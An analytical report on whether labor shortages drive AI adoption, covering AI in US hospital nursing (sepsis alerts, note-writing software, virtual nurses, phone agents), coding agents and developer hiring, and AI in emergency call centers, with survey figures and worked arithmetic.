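Hospital nurses lift and wash patients as elder care workers do, but they also spend much of a shift watching for changes in a patient's condition, reading records and writing notes. Software can help with the watching, reading and writing, and American hospitals have adopted it quickly. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI in 2025, and 61% used generative AI built into the patient record system. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reported that about 32% used such built-in generative AI a year earlier.

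Managers often link AI to a shortage of nurses. The American Hospital Association's *2026 Health Care Workforce Scan* (2025) cites persistent staffing shortages as a reason for new ways of delivering care. But forecasters, recruiters and unions disagree about how many nurses are missing and whether "shortage" is the right word.

### How short of nurses hospitals are

*Nurse Workforce Projections, 2023-2038* (2025), from HRSA, the federal agency that tracks the American health workforce, projects a shortage of registered nurses of 8% in 2028, or about 267,000 full-time jobs, and 3% in 2038. For licensed practical nurses, who train for a shorter time, it projects that the shortage will grow from 17% to 30% between 2028 and 2038. The consulting firm Mercer instead expects a surplus of nearly 30,000 registered nurses by 2028, according to Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania's health policy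 institute.

Nursing shortages also vary widely within the country. HRSA projects a 24% shortage of registered nurses outside metropolitan areas in 2028 and a 5% shortage inside them. It also projects that in 2038 California will be 22% short, while Wyoming will have 79% more nurses than it needs.

By hospitals' own figures, the nursing shortage has eased since the pandemic. The *2026 NSI National Health Care Retention & RN Staffing Report*, a survey of 527 hospitals by the recruitment firm NSI Nursing Solutions, found that turnover among registered nurses fell from 27.1% in 2021 to 16.4% in 2024, then rose to 17.6% in 2025. The vacancy rate was 8.6%, the lowest this decade, though the firm changed its formula this year. A third of hospitals still had at least 10% of their nursing jobs open, and filling one with an experienced nurse took 78 days on average.

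Turnover was highest in behavioral health (22.5%) and emergency departments (20.7%) and lowest in pediatrics (13.4%). Telemetry units, where patients wear heart monitors, took the longest to recruit for, at 87 days. NSI estimates that replacing one bedside nurse costs $60,090. At 17.6% turnover, that is about $10,600 a year for each job, or $5.10 an hour, on top of the $59.46 an hour in pay and benefits for a staff nurse. NSI sells nurse recruitment, so it gains from a high estimate.

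In England the vacancy rate for registered nurses fell from 6.1% to 5.3% in the year to June 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS Vacancy Statistics England, April 2015* (2026). Yet the Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union, argued in *Nurse shortage far worse than first thought, RCN analysis shows* (2026) that the shortage was worse than people had believed. Both can be right, because vacancies include only jobs that the employer has the money to fill. A hospital that cuts nursing jobs from its budget lowers its vacancy rate without hiring any nurses.

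The public health services in Wales and New Zealand are short of money to hire nurses more than they are short of applicants. Hundreds of newly qualified nurses and midwives in Wales could not get a job in the National Health Service, according to *Hundreds of new nurses and midwives not offered NHS roles* (Harland, 2026). The New Zealand Nurses Organisation's *Hundreds of nursing graduates left high and dry by Te Whatu Ora* (2026) reports that the country's public health service promised at least 1,800 graduate jobs for nearly 3,000 potential graduates, and also describes overflowing wards and chronic understaffing. The world, however, was short of about 5.8 million nurses in 2023, and the shortage was most acute in poorer countries, according to Health Policy Watch's *Critical Global Shortage of Nurses Undermines Universal Healthcare* (2025).

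### Working conditions or numbers

The largest American nurses' union denies that there is a nursing shortage. National Nurses United's *There is No Nurse Shortage* (2026) compares 4.91 million active nursing licenses with 3.76 million employed registered nurses, and concludes that about 1.15 million licensed nurses are not working as nurses because hospitals have made the job unsafe.

The 1.15 million includes more nurses than better conditions could bring back. Some have retired but kept their licenses. Others are nurse practitioners, who hold nursing licenses but whom the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as a separate occupation. In *Organizational Factors to Reattract Nurses to Hospital Employment*, Lasater, McHugh and Muir (2026) surveyed 4,043 nurses who had left hospital jobs within five years and were not working in health care, and found that 56% had retired.

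The answers from the other 1,778 nurses support the union's explanation better than its total. About 65% said adequate staffing would make them more likely to return, 59% named better pay and benefits, and 59% named flexible schedules. Only 8% said nothing would bring them back. The survey reached only nurses who had kept their license, who are probably more willing to return than nurses who leave in general. In an earlier survey of 7,887 nurses who had left health care, *Top Factors in Nurses Ending Health Care Employment Between 2018 and 2021* (Muir, Porat-Dahlerbruch and colleagues, 2024) found that planned retirement (39%) was a more common reason for leaving than burnout (26%) or insufficient staffing (21%).

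On this account, nurses leave understaffed wards, which makes the shortage worse. Technology that makes the job easier could slow these losses, as monitors may have done in Japanese nursing homes, but there is no evidence of this among nurses so far. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review from November 2026, found no long-term study showing that AI itself improved nurse retention.

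### Alerts for deteriorating patients

Predicting which inpatients will get worse is the most mature use of AI in nursing. According to Richwine and colleagues, 70% of American hospitals did this in 2025. The software recalculates each patient's risk score from vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the record, and alerts a nurse or doctor when the score passes a threshold. It does part of the nurse's job of noticing when a patient is deteriorating.

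One of the most widely used alerts did much worse than its developer had reported. Epic, the largest American supplier of patient record systems, built a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. They measured how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They found 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

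At the threshold the hospital used, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one, and doctors were already treating most of the patients who had it. Of the roughly 6,970 flagged patients, 183, or one in 38, had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. Epic later revised the model. An alert like this adds to a nurse's work, and staff who answer many false alarms may begin to ignore the real ones.

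Kaiser Permanente, a large Californian health system, got better results by adding nurses to review its software's alerts. The software estimated which patients outside intensive care would deteriorate within about 12 hours. Nurses working remotely reviewed the alerts first and called the hospital's own staff when a patient needed attention. Gabriel Escobar and colleagues studied the system's staggered introduction in 19 hospitals and reported in 2020 that patients who reached the alert threshold were 16% less likely to die within 30 days where it was running, after adjustment for differences between patients. The hospitals did not adopt it at random, so other improvements made over the same period could account for some of the gain.

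In a trial published in 2025, Sarah Rossetti and colleagues at Columbia University tested a different system, CONCERN, which scores patients' risk based on how nurses record their work. A worried nurse checks vital signs more often than the schedule requires and writes more comments, sometimes before the readings change much. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units to use the score or carry on as usual, and followed about 60,900 hospital stays. Patients in the units with the score had a 36% lower risk of death at any given time, and their stays were 11% shorter.

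CONCERN relies on the extra checks nurses make when they are worried about a patient. On a ward so short of staff that nurses only make the scheduled checks, the software would have less to detect. It looks labor-complementary in Acemoglu's terms, and a shortage should make it less valuable. Epic's alert was also less useful on a busy ward, because staff had to find time for eight assessments per case.

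### AI that writes notes

Hospitals adopted AI for documentation faster than for any other clinical use. The software records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the note, which the clinician corrects and signs. Richwine and colleagues found that 73% of hospitals used it in 2025.

The usual AI note-taking software was built for doctors. A trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, published in 2025, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two such products or to neither. Doctors with one product spent about 9.5% less time on their notes than those without AI, while the other product made no clear difference. A doctor's note is mostly text, which language models write well. Hospital nurses mainly fill in fields, such as a pain score, the amount of fluid a patient has drunk or the state of a wound, so the software has to put each spoken remark in the right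 field. A wrong entry can be dangerous because other staff will use it to decide on treatment. The doctors' results are therefore an uncertain guide to how much time nurses will save.

Fewer hospitals, 33%, use software that summarizes a patient's record for the next nurse at the change of shift. An omission from the summary can harm the patient, and the nurse who receives it is the least able to notice what is missing. The outgoing nurse has to check the summary, which uses up some of the time the software saves.

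### Remote nurses

In virtual nursing, a nurse at a remote desk talks to patients through a screen and camera in the room. The remote nurse takes the medical history on admission and explains medicines before discharge. The nurse may also watch several patients at once while software monitors them for signs that one is about to fall. Nurses on the ward still do the physical work.

Virtual nursing moves work to another nurse, so it relieves a shortage only if the remote nurse can cover more patients or would not have taken a job on a ward. A nurse whose back can no longer take the lifting, for example, might stay in the profession by working remotely. In a 2024 study, K. Jane Muir and colleagues surveyed 880 hospital nurses who worked alongside virtual nurses. Of these, 57% said that virtual nursing had not reduced their workload, and one in ten said it had increased it. Just over half thought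 that care had improved. The survey recorded the opinions of the nurses whom virtual nursing is meant to help, but did not measure their workload.

Kaiser's alert program is stronger evidence for remote nurses, though for the narrower task of filtering alerts. Its nurses did not take over admissions or discharges.

### AI agents that phone patients

The newest systems are AI agents that phone patients, for example before an operation to check that they know when to stop eating, or afterward to ask about pain, fever and medicines. They pass the call to a person if an answer is worrying. Hospital nurses have made such calls for years when they had time. About 32% of American hospitals used some kind of patient-facing chatbot in 2025, but that includes website chatbots that only answer questions in writing.

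The American company Hippocratic AI advertised its agents at $9 an hour in 2024. A staff nurse costs $59.46 an hour, so the gap is large enough that a nurse shortage would hardly matter to the decision to adopt the agents. If a shortage raised the cost of a nurse by 10%, the saving would grow from about $50 an hour to $56.

Reliability is harder to establish. The company had more than 6,000 clinicians, most of them nurses, play patients in over 300,000 test calls, and reported that its latest system gave correct advice more than 99% of the time. At an error rate of half a percent, a hospital that makes 1,000 calls a day would still give five patients wrong advice each day. Clinicians also know how to describe a symptom, and patients who are confused, frightened or hard of hearing could be more difficult for the system. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a 2025 review, describes a study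 of real patients in which AI-assisted follow-up after surgery worked about as well as manual follow-up and took far less staff time.

An AI agent that catches some infections adds protection if nobody was phoning patients before, but a hospital that uses it to replace a nurse's calls loses someone who could hear that a patient was breathless.

### Do shortages drive the purchases?

No published study appears to compare hospitals' nurse vacancies or turnover with their adoption of AI. The closest is *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026), which covers documentation AI in 2,784 hospitals that use Epic's records system. The researchers measured workload as outpatient visits plus inpatient days per full-time employee. After adjusting for size, finances, location and ownership, they found that 73.1% of the busiest quarter of hospitals had adopted the technology,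 compared with 61.7% of the least busy quarter.

This may be evidence for labor scarcity, but the measure has two weaknesses. It counts all employees, so a hospital could have a heavy workload and no shortage of nurses. It also gives an outpatient visit the same weight as a full inpatient day. For example, a hospital with 600 employees, 30,000 inpatient days and 50,000 visits scores 133. Another with 600 employees, 15,000 inpatient days and 100,000 visits scores 192, although its staff may be no busier. Doctors use documentation AI most in clinics, so the score may partly reflect which hospitals have large clinics.

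Money and organization matter at least as much. The table adds 2024 figures from ASTP/ONC, the federal health technology office, on predictive AI, the kind behind most alerts. These figures are not adjusted for other differences between hospitals.

| Hospitals compared | Technology | Lower rate | Higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least busy and busiest quarter | Documentation AI, 2025 | 61.7% | 73.1% |
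| Lowest and highest quarter by operating margin | Documentation AI, 2025 | 58.0% | 67.6% |
| Outside and inside metropolitan areas | Documentation AI, 2025 | 54.3% | 64.7% |
| For-profit and nonprofit | Documentation AI, 2025 | 28.8% | 70.2% |
| Rural and urban | Predictive AI, 2024 | 56% | 81% |
| Independent and part of a hospital system | Predictive AI, 2024 | 37% | 86% |

After adjusting for many hospital characteristics in the 2025 data, Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely to use predictive AI, and those with Epic's records were 21 points more likely. Large hospitals and those with high margins were also more likely to use AI, and hospitals in deprived areas were less likely. A system can negotiate one contract and train one team for twenty hospitals, and a hospital with Epic can often switch on a tool already in its record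 system. Both lower the fixed cost of adoption, which a labor shortage does not reduce.

Geographic differences also suggest that labor scarcity does not decide which hospitals adopt AI first. HRSA's projected nursing shortage for 2028 is almost five times as large outside metropolitan areas as inside them, yet hospitals outside those areas use less AI.

Regional figures weakly support the scarcity explanation. Documentation AI is least common in the Midwest (54.9%) and most common in the South (69.5%). Similarly, NSI reports the lowest nurse turnover in the north-central states (16.2%) and the highest in the southeast (18.7%). But hospitals in the north-central states also take the longest to fill a nursing job. With so few regions, the match could easily be due to chance.

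NSI asked hospitals what they do when they are short of nurses. The ten most common answers included extra shifts for part-time staff, overtime, bonuses, travel nurses and higher pay. None of the ten was AI or any other technology, though "modifying the nursing care model" may include virtual nursing at some hospitals. A travel nurse costs $91 an hour but can start within weeks and do the whole job.

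### Time for patients or fewer nurses

Managers say that AI gives nurses more time with patients. AONL's *AHA podcast explores AI and the future of staffing* summarizes an American Hospital Association podcast in which a speaker described AI as a smarter early-warning system that doesn't replace clinical judgment. In a survey for McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, more than 80% of nurses said AI could improve patient care at least somewhat.

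National Nurses United dismisses "empty promises of technological efficiency" and wants legal limits on the number of patients per nurse. Its objection is mainly about who gets the time AI saves. On a ward with 30 patients and six nurses, five nurses could do the same work if AI saved each of the six two hours of a twelve-hour shift. No tool in the trials described here saves close to that much time, but several used together might. A hospital could also cut the sixth nurse based on a promised saving.

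Some of the most capable nurse staffing tools aim to cut labor costs, according to *A Ratio Cannot See a Machine*, a commentary from November 2026. It cites a large emergency department that used predictions of patient numbers to schedule its nurses. The main result its managers reported was a lower hourly cost of nurse staffing, without measurable harm to patient flow. A planned trial of 660 participants will test whether generative AI can allocate nurses and nursing assistants in a way that reduces burnout, overtime and the use of travel nurses, according to BiotechHunter's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nurse Staffing Study*. Its results are not due until 2029.

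Nurses at Montefiore, a hospital in the Bronx, joined a large strike in New York City in early 2026. Months later, a dozen of them learned that their jobs would be replaced through a contract with Datavant, a health data company that uses AI. Jacobin's *Bronx Hospital Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Their Jobs* (2026) reports that their union says this violates protections won in the strike. The World Socialist Web Site's *Montefiore moves to eliminate 12 Bronx nursing positions in AI restructuring* (2026) argues that the union contract never contained meaningful protection. Both outlets are hostile to the hospital's management. Still, the jobs were filled, so a shortage of nurses can't be the reason for replacing them.

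Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh ratified a three-year contract in October 2026 after voting to authorize a strike. Staffing was a major issue in the talks, according to *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases* (Goldstein, 2026). The contract also includes limits on AI, which *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) calls a first.

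State law restricts hospitals more firmly where it sets a minimum number of nurses. California has set such minimums since 2004 and now requires at least one nurse for every five patients on ordinary medical and surgical wards and one for every two in intensive care. AI doesn't count toward the minimum, so a hospital there can use the time it saves to improve care but not to go below the ratio. In a state without such a law, the same tool could lead a hospital to cut a nursing job. A 2025 study that National Nurses United cites found that nurses in California report less burnout and less intention to leave than nurses in three other states. A minimum also makes vacancies more expensive, because a hospital that can't staff its beds may have to close some of them.

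A few states have also regulated how AI may present itself. A 2025 Oregon law prohibits nonhuman entities, including AI, from using titles such as "registered nurse". A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits AI products from implying, in advertising or in use, that a licensed health professional is giving the advice. Both laws require honesty toward patients, but neither stops a hospital from giving an AI agent the calls its nurses used to make.

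## Software development

By mid-2026, 90% of professional software developers used AI coding agents at work at least weekly, according to *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a worldwide survey of more than 15,000 developers by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Four years earlier, when American employers were competing hardest for developers, nobody sold a coding agent. Most of the increase in AI use came after employers had cut back on hiring.

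### Hiring and AI tools since 2020

The pandemic set off a hiring rush. Employment at American software publishers grew 10.4% a year from February 2020 to October 2022 and then stopped growing, according to payroll data analyzed in *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026). Job postings for developers fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* describes both the rush and the cutback as sharper than in any other industry.

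The table shows these changes alongside the spread of AI tools. The job posting data come from FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, an index of advertisements on the job site Indeed. Most of the usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), which summarizes the programming question-and-answer site's yearly surveys.

| Period | Demand for developers in the United States | AI coding tools |
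|---|---|---|
| 2020 to mid-2022 | Hiring rush | OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot came out in late 2021 |
| Late 2022 and 2023 | Postings fell steeply | ChatGPT came out in November 2022; 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023 |
| 2024 | Postings mostly flat | 62% used AI tools |
| 2025 | Postings 34% below their February 2020 level in early February | 79% used AI tools, 31% used agents |
| 2026 | Postings 28% below that level in May | 59% used agents in April |

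After job postings collapsed, AI use among developers rose by 17 or 18 percentage points a year, and the use of agents nearly doubled within about a year. Stack Overflow first asked about AI in 2023, so its surveys don't measure earlier growth. If almost nobody used AI to write code before Copilot, the share rose 44 points in under two years. That was faster than the later growth, and some of the rise came during the hiring rush. Scarcity may have helped the earliest tools spread, but it can't explain why adoption kept growing after employers stopped competing for developers.

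Developers also switched tools quickly. JetBrains found that use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 18% of developers in January 2026 to 39% by the middle of the year. Copilot fell from 29% to 21% in a year, although 79% of developers still knew of it. These shifts suggest that developers were looking for the most capable tool.

Surveys of this kind probably overstate use. According to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*, Stack Overflow's respondents chose to take part, and the question changed in 2026. JetBrains weights its answers to match the world's developers and counts only professionals, while Stack Overflow's April survey included students and academics. These differences may explain part of the gap between 90% and 59%.

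Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 38% of students in the April survey used agents daily, compared with 40% of developers. Students have no employer who is short of staff and save nobody a salary, so neither labor scarcity nor high pay can explain why nearly as many of them use agents daily.

Estimates of how much code AI writes are less certain. *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a developer's blog post about a survey of 7,258 web developers, reports an average of 28% in 2025 and 56% in 2026. The developers estimated the share themselves, and the survey's organizer, quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey*, warns that a survey about AI attracts people who already use it. The share of code AI writes also overstates its share of the work, because developers spend much of their time deciding what to build and checking the result.

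### Why code suits AI

Programmers have published large amounts of code on public sites, often with comments, bug reports and fixes. Language models learn from text, so they have had far more examples of programming than of work such as caring for a frail patient.

Code is also easy to check. A developer can write a test that says a function must return $8 in tax on a $100 purchase at a rate of 8%. An agent can run the test, read the error message and try again without supervision. AI companies use such tests in training too, rewarding a model when its code passes. Care homes have no equivalent, because a robot that learned to lift residents by trial and error could injure them.

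Cheap checks also lower the cost of failures in the adoption rule. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $1 and half of its attempts fail. If a test catches every failure, the agent can retry until it succeeds, and a working result costs $2 on average. If there is no test and each failure costs $200, the average attempt costs $1 + 0.5 × $200 = $101. The same agent can therefore be worth adopting with the test but not without it.

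Developers can usually undo mistakes because they keep a record of every change and can return to an earlier version. Undoing mistakes is harder once customers are using the code. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI used it to write code in areas they knew and 61% to find bugs, but 20% used it to release, run or repair live systems. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) found that 48% of respondents trusted AI's output when they could easily verify it, while 7% trusted it with important decisions.

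The people who build AI tools are programmers, so they notice a coding tool's faults when they use it in their own work, and they can fix them. Users can do the same. OpenCode, an open-source agent with no large company behind it, had reached 7% of developers by mid-2026. A nurse who finds a fault in an alert system has to wait for the supplier to fix it. Coding tools also need no new equipment, and a developer can try one in an afternoon.

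A program can pass all its tests and still have a security hole, because tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for. Sonar's *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!*, based on more than 1,100 responses, reports that faster code generation hasn't brought the large productivity gains many expected, because developers now have to verify so much more code. Sonar sells software that checks code, so it has an interest in that finding.

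### High pay without a shortage

The adoption rule implies that high pay can justify buying a tool even without a labor shortage. Suppose a coding agent costs $200 a month. To cover its price, it has to save two hours a month for a developer who costs the employer $100 an hour. A tool at the same price has to save ten hours a month for a care aide who costs $20 an hour. If a shortage raised the developer's cost by 10%, the agent would still need to save about 1.8 hours, so the shortage matters much less here than the difference in pay.

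Pay data show little sign of labor scarcity by the time agents spread. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the job site's research group, found that advertised pay for software development rose 2.1% in the year to December 2025, probably less than consumer prices rose. Crane and Soto saw no break in coders' average pay in 2022 either. Average pay can mislead, though, because it rises when a company stops hiring juniors, even if nobody gets a raise.

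High pay is not enough on its own, since people have built few agents for the work of oral surgeons.

Some kinds of developer may still have been scarce. Indeed Hiring Lab found that senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase in American developer postings between May 2025 and May 2026, and that jobs with AI in the title accounted for 37%. More postings for senior staff don't prove that employers can't find them, but a company may well have hundreds of applicants for a junior job and none for a senior one.

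Cybersecurity is a similar case. ISC2, which certifies security professionals, estimated a worldwide shortfall of 4.8 million workers in 2024. But the employers and staff it surveyed named a lack of budget as the main cause, ahead of a lack of qualified people, which means much of the shortfall consists of jobs that employers didn't have the money to fill.

These gaps could support the scarcity explanation if companies bought AI to do work they lacked senior developers for, as Carioli and colleagues suggest some German firms did. But developers mostly use AI to write familiar code and find bugs, which junior developers could also do. AI can still relieve a shortage of senior developers if it saves them more time than they spend checking its code.

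### Whether AI reduced hiring

Crane and Soto tested whether AI had slowed the growth of coding jobs. They used the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate and defined coders as people in the occupations where programming matters most, about 3.7% of all workers. The number of coders grew about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT and about 1% a year afterward.

Some of that slowdown came from trouble in the industries that employ coders. To remove it, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coding jobs would have grown if they had kept pace with the other jobs around them:

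expected growth = sum over industries of (industry's share of coders × growth of its other jobs)

The benchmark for coding jobs is the growth they would have if they grew as fast as other jobs in the same industries. For example, if 40% of coders work in industries whose other jobs grow 3% and 60% in industries whose other jobs grow 1%, the benchmark is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.8%. Relative to this benchmark, coding jobs grew about 3.2 points a year more slowly after ChatGPT than before. Over three years the shortfall comes to about 500,000 jobs, though Crane and Soto caution against treating this as the number AI eliminated, since many of the people who would have held these jobs will have found other work.

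The timing is a problem for the AI explanation. A statistical test dated the break in the trend to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, and the gap became wide only in mid-2024. Interest rates had begun rising in March 2022, and people were spending less time online as the pandemic eased. A tax change that year also required American firms to spread deductions for research, including developers' salaries, over five years. The estimates are also sensitive to who counts as a coder. When Crane and Soto made the group about a quarter larger or smaller, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

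*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) compares firms using LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By this measure, 10,433 firms had adopted generative AI by March 2025, and they accounted for about 16% of the jobs in the data.

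Junior employment at firms that adopted AI followed the same path as at other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms, while senior employment showed no break from its earlier trend. The adopters hired fewer juniors but did not dismiss more of them. The study covers all occupations, and the decline was steepest in those most exposed to AI, which include software development.

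Hosseini and Lichtinger also considered whether a shortage of junior staff had led firms to adopt AI. If it had, the adopters should have been losing juniors before 2023 while still advertising for them. Adopters were not losing juniors before 2023, and their junior postings fell along with junior employment. For these firms, at least, a shortage of juniors did not lead to adoption.

*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve Board staff, found that firms that used more AI did not go on to advertise fewer jobs in total. It followed postings by about a million American firms from September 2023 to November 2025, and measured each firm's use of AI by the share of its earlier postings that asked for AI skills. Taken literally, the estimates imply that AI raised total postings by between 0.04% and 0.13% in 2025, which is practically zero. A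 comparison of industries instead of firms also found no fall.

Liu and Webber note that this is compatible with fewer junior jobs, since a firm that hires fewer programmers may hire more salespeople. Their measure of AI use also leaves out firms whose staff use chatbots and coding agents but whose job advertisements don't mention AI.

Two other Federal Reserve studies disagree about exposed occupations, although both use the same database of job postings and exposure measures from Anthropic.

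- Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), from the New York Fed, found that postings for exposed occupations began falling relative to others before ChatGPT and that the gap stopped widening after 2023. Within those occupations, junior and senior postings moved together.
- Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a Dallas Fed analysis, compared occupations within the same industry in Texas. For every 10 points more of its tasks that AI could automate, an occupation had 5% fewer postings by the end of 2023 and about 8% fewer by early 2025. The national pattern was similar.

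Comparing within industries controls for a general slump in technology, but not for technology companies having overhired developers in particular. Some of the Dallas estimate may therefore reflect the end of the hiring rush. The New York result also doesn't rule out Hosseini and Lichtinger's, because a 9% loss of junior jobs at firms with 16% of employment is about 1.4% of all junior jobs, which could be hard to see in national postings.

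AI probably didn't cause most of the collapse in developer job postings in 2022 and 2023, which began before AI tools were widely used. It is more likely to have caused some of the weakness in junior hiring since then.

### When adoption changes scarcity

If AI reduces hiring, it also reduces the labor scarcity that is supposed to explain its adoption. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) measures market tightness, the ratio of vacancies to people looking for work. Since 2023, tightness has stayed below its pre-pandemic level for workers in occupations and industries with high AI exposure and adoption, but it has mostly recovered for workers with low exposure. In the high-exposure group, unemployed people have become less likely to find a job, but employed people have not become more likely to lose one.

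A simple model shows how this can mislead a researcher. Let A be AI adoption in an occupation and S its labor scarcity:

A = b × S + u

S = v − c × A

Here b is how much scarcity encourages adoption and c is how much adoption reduces scarcity. The term u stands for capability, which varies between occupations, and v for everything else that affects hiring, such as interest rates. If u and v are unrelated, the correlation between adoption and scarcity has the same sign as

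b × (variance of v) − c × (variance of u)

Suppose b is 0.5, c is 0.2, and capability varies four times as much as the other influences on hiring. The result is 0.5 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = −0.3. Occupations with more AI then have less scarcity, even though scarcity encourages adoption. A comparison that includes software, where capability is so high, is especially likely to hide the effect of scarcity.

Cheaper software may also increase demand for developers, which could reverse the bias. Suppose AI cuts the hours needed to build a program by 20%. If customers then buy 10% more software, developers work 0.8 × 1.1 = 88% of their former hours. If customers buy 40% more, developers work 112% of their former hours, and companies may run short of developers again.

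Indeed Hiring Lab found that American developer postings rose almost 15% between the launch of Claude Code in February 2025 and mid-2026, while postings overall fell 7%. The occupations most exposed to AI lost the most postings between 2022 and 2026, but recovered the most in the last year of that period. Whether AI appears to go with weak or strong hiring therefore depends on the years chosen. AI companies' own hiring is too small to explain the recovery, since they employ less than 2% of American coders by Crane and Soto's generous estimate.

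Measuring scarcity before the tools arrive, as Carioli and colleagues did with vacancies from 2017, avoids much of this problem, but it doesn't help if employers act on what they expect AI to do. Dismissing staff is costly, so a company that expects AI to write its routine code in two years may stop hiring juniors now. Crane and Soto consider this a plausible reason why hiring slowed so early, as do Hosseini and Lichtinger. The labor market would then loosen before the company deploys anything, and a researcher who looks only at the dates would conclude that scarcity had nothing to do with AI.

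## Where shortages put immature AI into safety-relevant roles

Software developers can usually undo an AI agent's mistakes, but an emergency call center can't undo the harm from a missed heart attack. AI should therefore have to be more reliable before it enters safety-relevant roles. Developers of driverless trucks, for example, tested them for years before removing the driver. A shortage can weaken the reliability requirement, because it changes what people compare the system with and gives officials a reason to waive the rules that would keep it out.

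### The comparison with an empty post

Suppose a trained call-taker recognizes 95 of every 100 emergencies and an AI system recognizes 80. If people can fill every shift, there is no reason to use the AI. But if 20% of shifts are unfilled and nobody answers the calls on them, using the AI on those shifts would recognize 80 of every 100 emergencies that would otherwise be missed.

| Who answers | Calculation | Emergencies caught out of 100 |
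|---|---|---|
| People on every shift | 95 | 95 |
| People, with 20% of shifts empty | 0.8 × 95 | 76 |
| AI on every shift | 80 | 80 |
| People on 80% of shifts, AI on the empty ones | 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 | 92 |

Suppose the staff at an emergency center catch 95 of every 100 emergencies on the shifts they cover, an AI catches 80, and 20% of shifts are unfilled. The staff alone then catch 76 of every 100 overall, and a manager who compares 76 with 80 might replace them all with AI. Using AI only on the empty shifts would catch 92, which is 12 more than using it on every shift. The shortage justifies filling gaps with AI, but not replacing the people who are there. If u is the share of unfilled shifts, AI on every shift beats people alone once u is above about 16%. Using AI only in the gaps catches 95 − 15u, which is more than 80 as long as anyone still works at the center.

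Comparing the AI with an empty post would also justify a much worse system. An AI that recognized only 10 emergencies in 100 would still raise the total from 76 to 78. But calls on an unfilled shift usually go to colleagues, who may be tired and busy but still catch some emergencies. If they catch 60 out of 100, the understaffed center catches 88 overall, and an AI that catches fewer than 60 would lower that total. An agency therefore can't know whether the AI helps until it measures how many emergencies are caught now when a shift is empty.

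The benefit can also shrink after the AI arrives. If managers recruit less because the AI covers unfilled shifts, and the share of those shifts grows from 20% to 40%, the center catches 89 emergencies instead of 92. That is still far better than the 76 it caught when it was understaffed and had no AI, so a manager comparing the two would see a success even while the service was getting worse.

Supervising the AI also takes staff. Suppose the center has people for 80 of every 100 shifts and moves five of them to supervision, so that AI answers calls on 25 shifts and each supervisor watches five of those. The remaining call-takers catch 0.75 × 95, or about 71. The supervisors have to raise the AI's success rate from 80% to 83% to match the 92 caught without supervision. If they raise it to 90%, the center catches about 94. Supervision is worth it in this example, but a center that is already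 short of people will find it hard to spare anyone.

### Exemptions, and what keeps AI out

Licensing laws keep AI out of many safety-relevant roles, but regulators can grant exemptions. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules so that companies can test AI (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). According to Government Technology, the office had made one such agreement, with a company called ElizaChat, before letting AI renew prescriptions.

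Liability remains after a waiver, and it may keep out even AI systems that would do more good than harm. A wrong answer from an AI leaves a record and a company to sue, while harm from an unfilled post is harder to trace to anyone. An employer could therefore face less legal risk by offering no service than by offering an imperfect one.

Unions can slow adoption through contracts and lawsuits, as nurses in Pittsburgh and truck drivers in California have tried to do. Public opposition can also slow it. People who call an emergency number can't switch providers, so they take their objections to politicians.

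### Emergency calls

American 911 emergency call centers can't turn callers away when they are short of staff. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of centers were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications workers. The figure combines centers that use AI with centers that are only considering it, so it is weak evidence of deployment. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks, such as transcribing calls, translating and answering non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it would never replace human public safety workers.

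Lake County, Indiana, is the clearest case of a shortage leading to AI adoption. CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (2026) links the decision to a critical staffing shortage. AVA, the AI call-taker, handled more than 35,000 calls within months. Taking non-emergency calls frees staff for urgent ones, but some callers on a non-emergency line have an emergency without realizing it. If that were true of one caller in 500, 35,000 calls would include 70 emergencies, and a system that recognized 80% of them would miss 14. The center doesn't seem to have published either rate.

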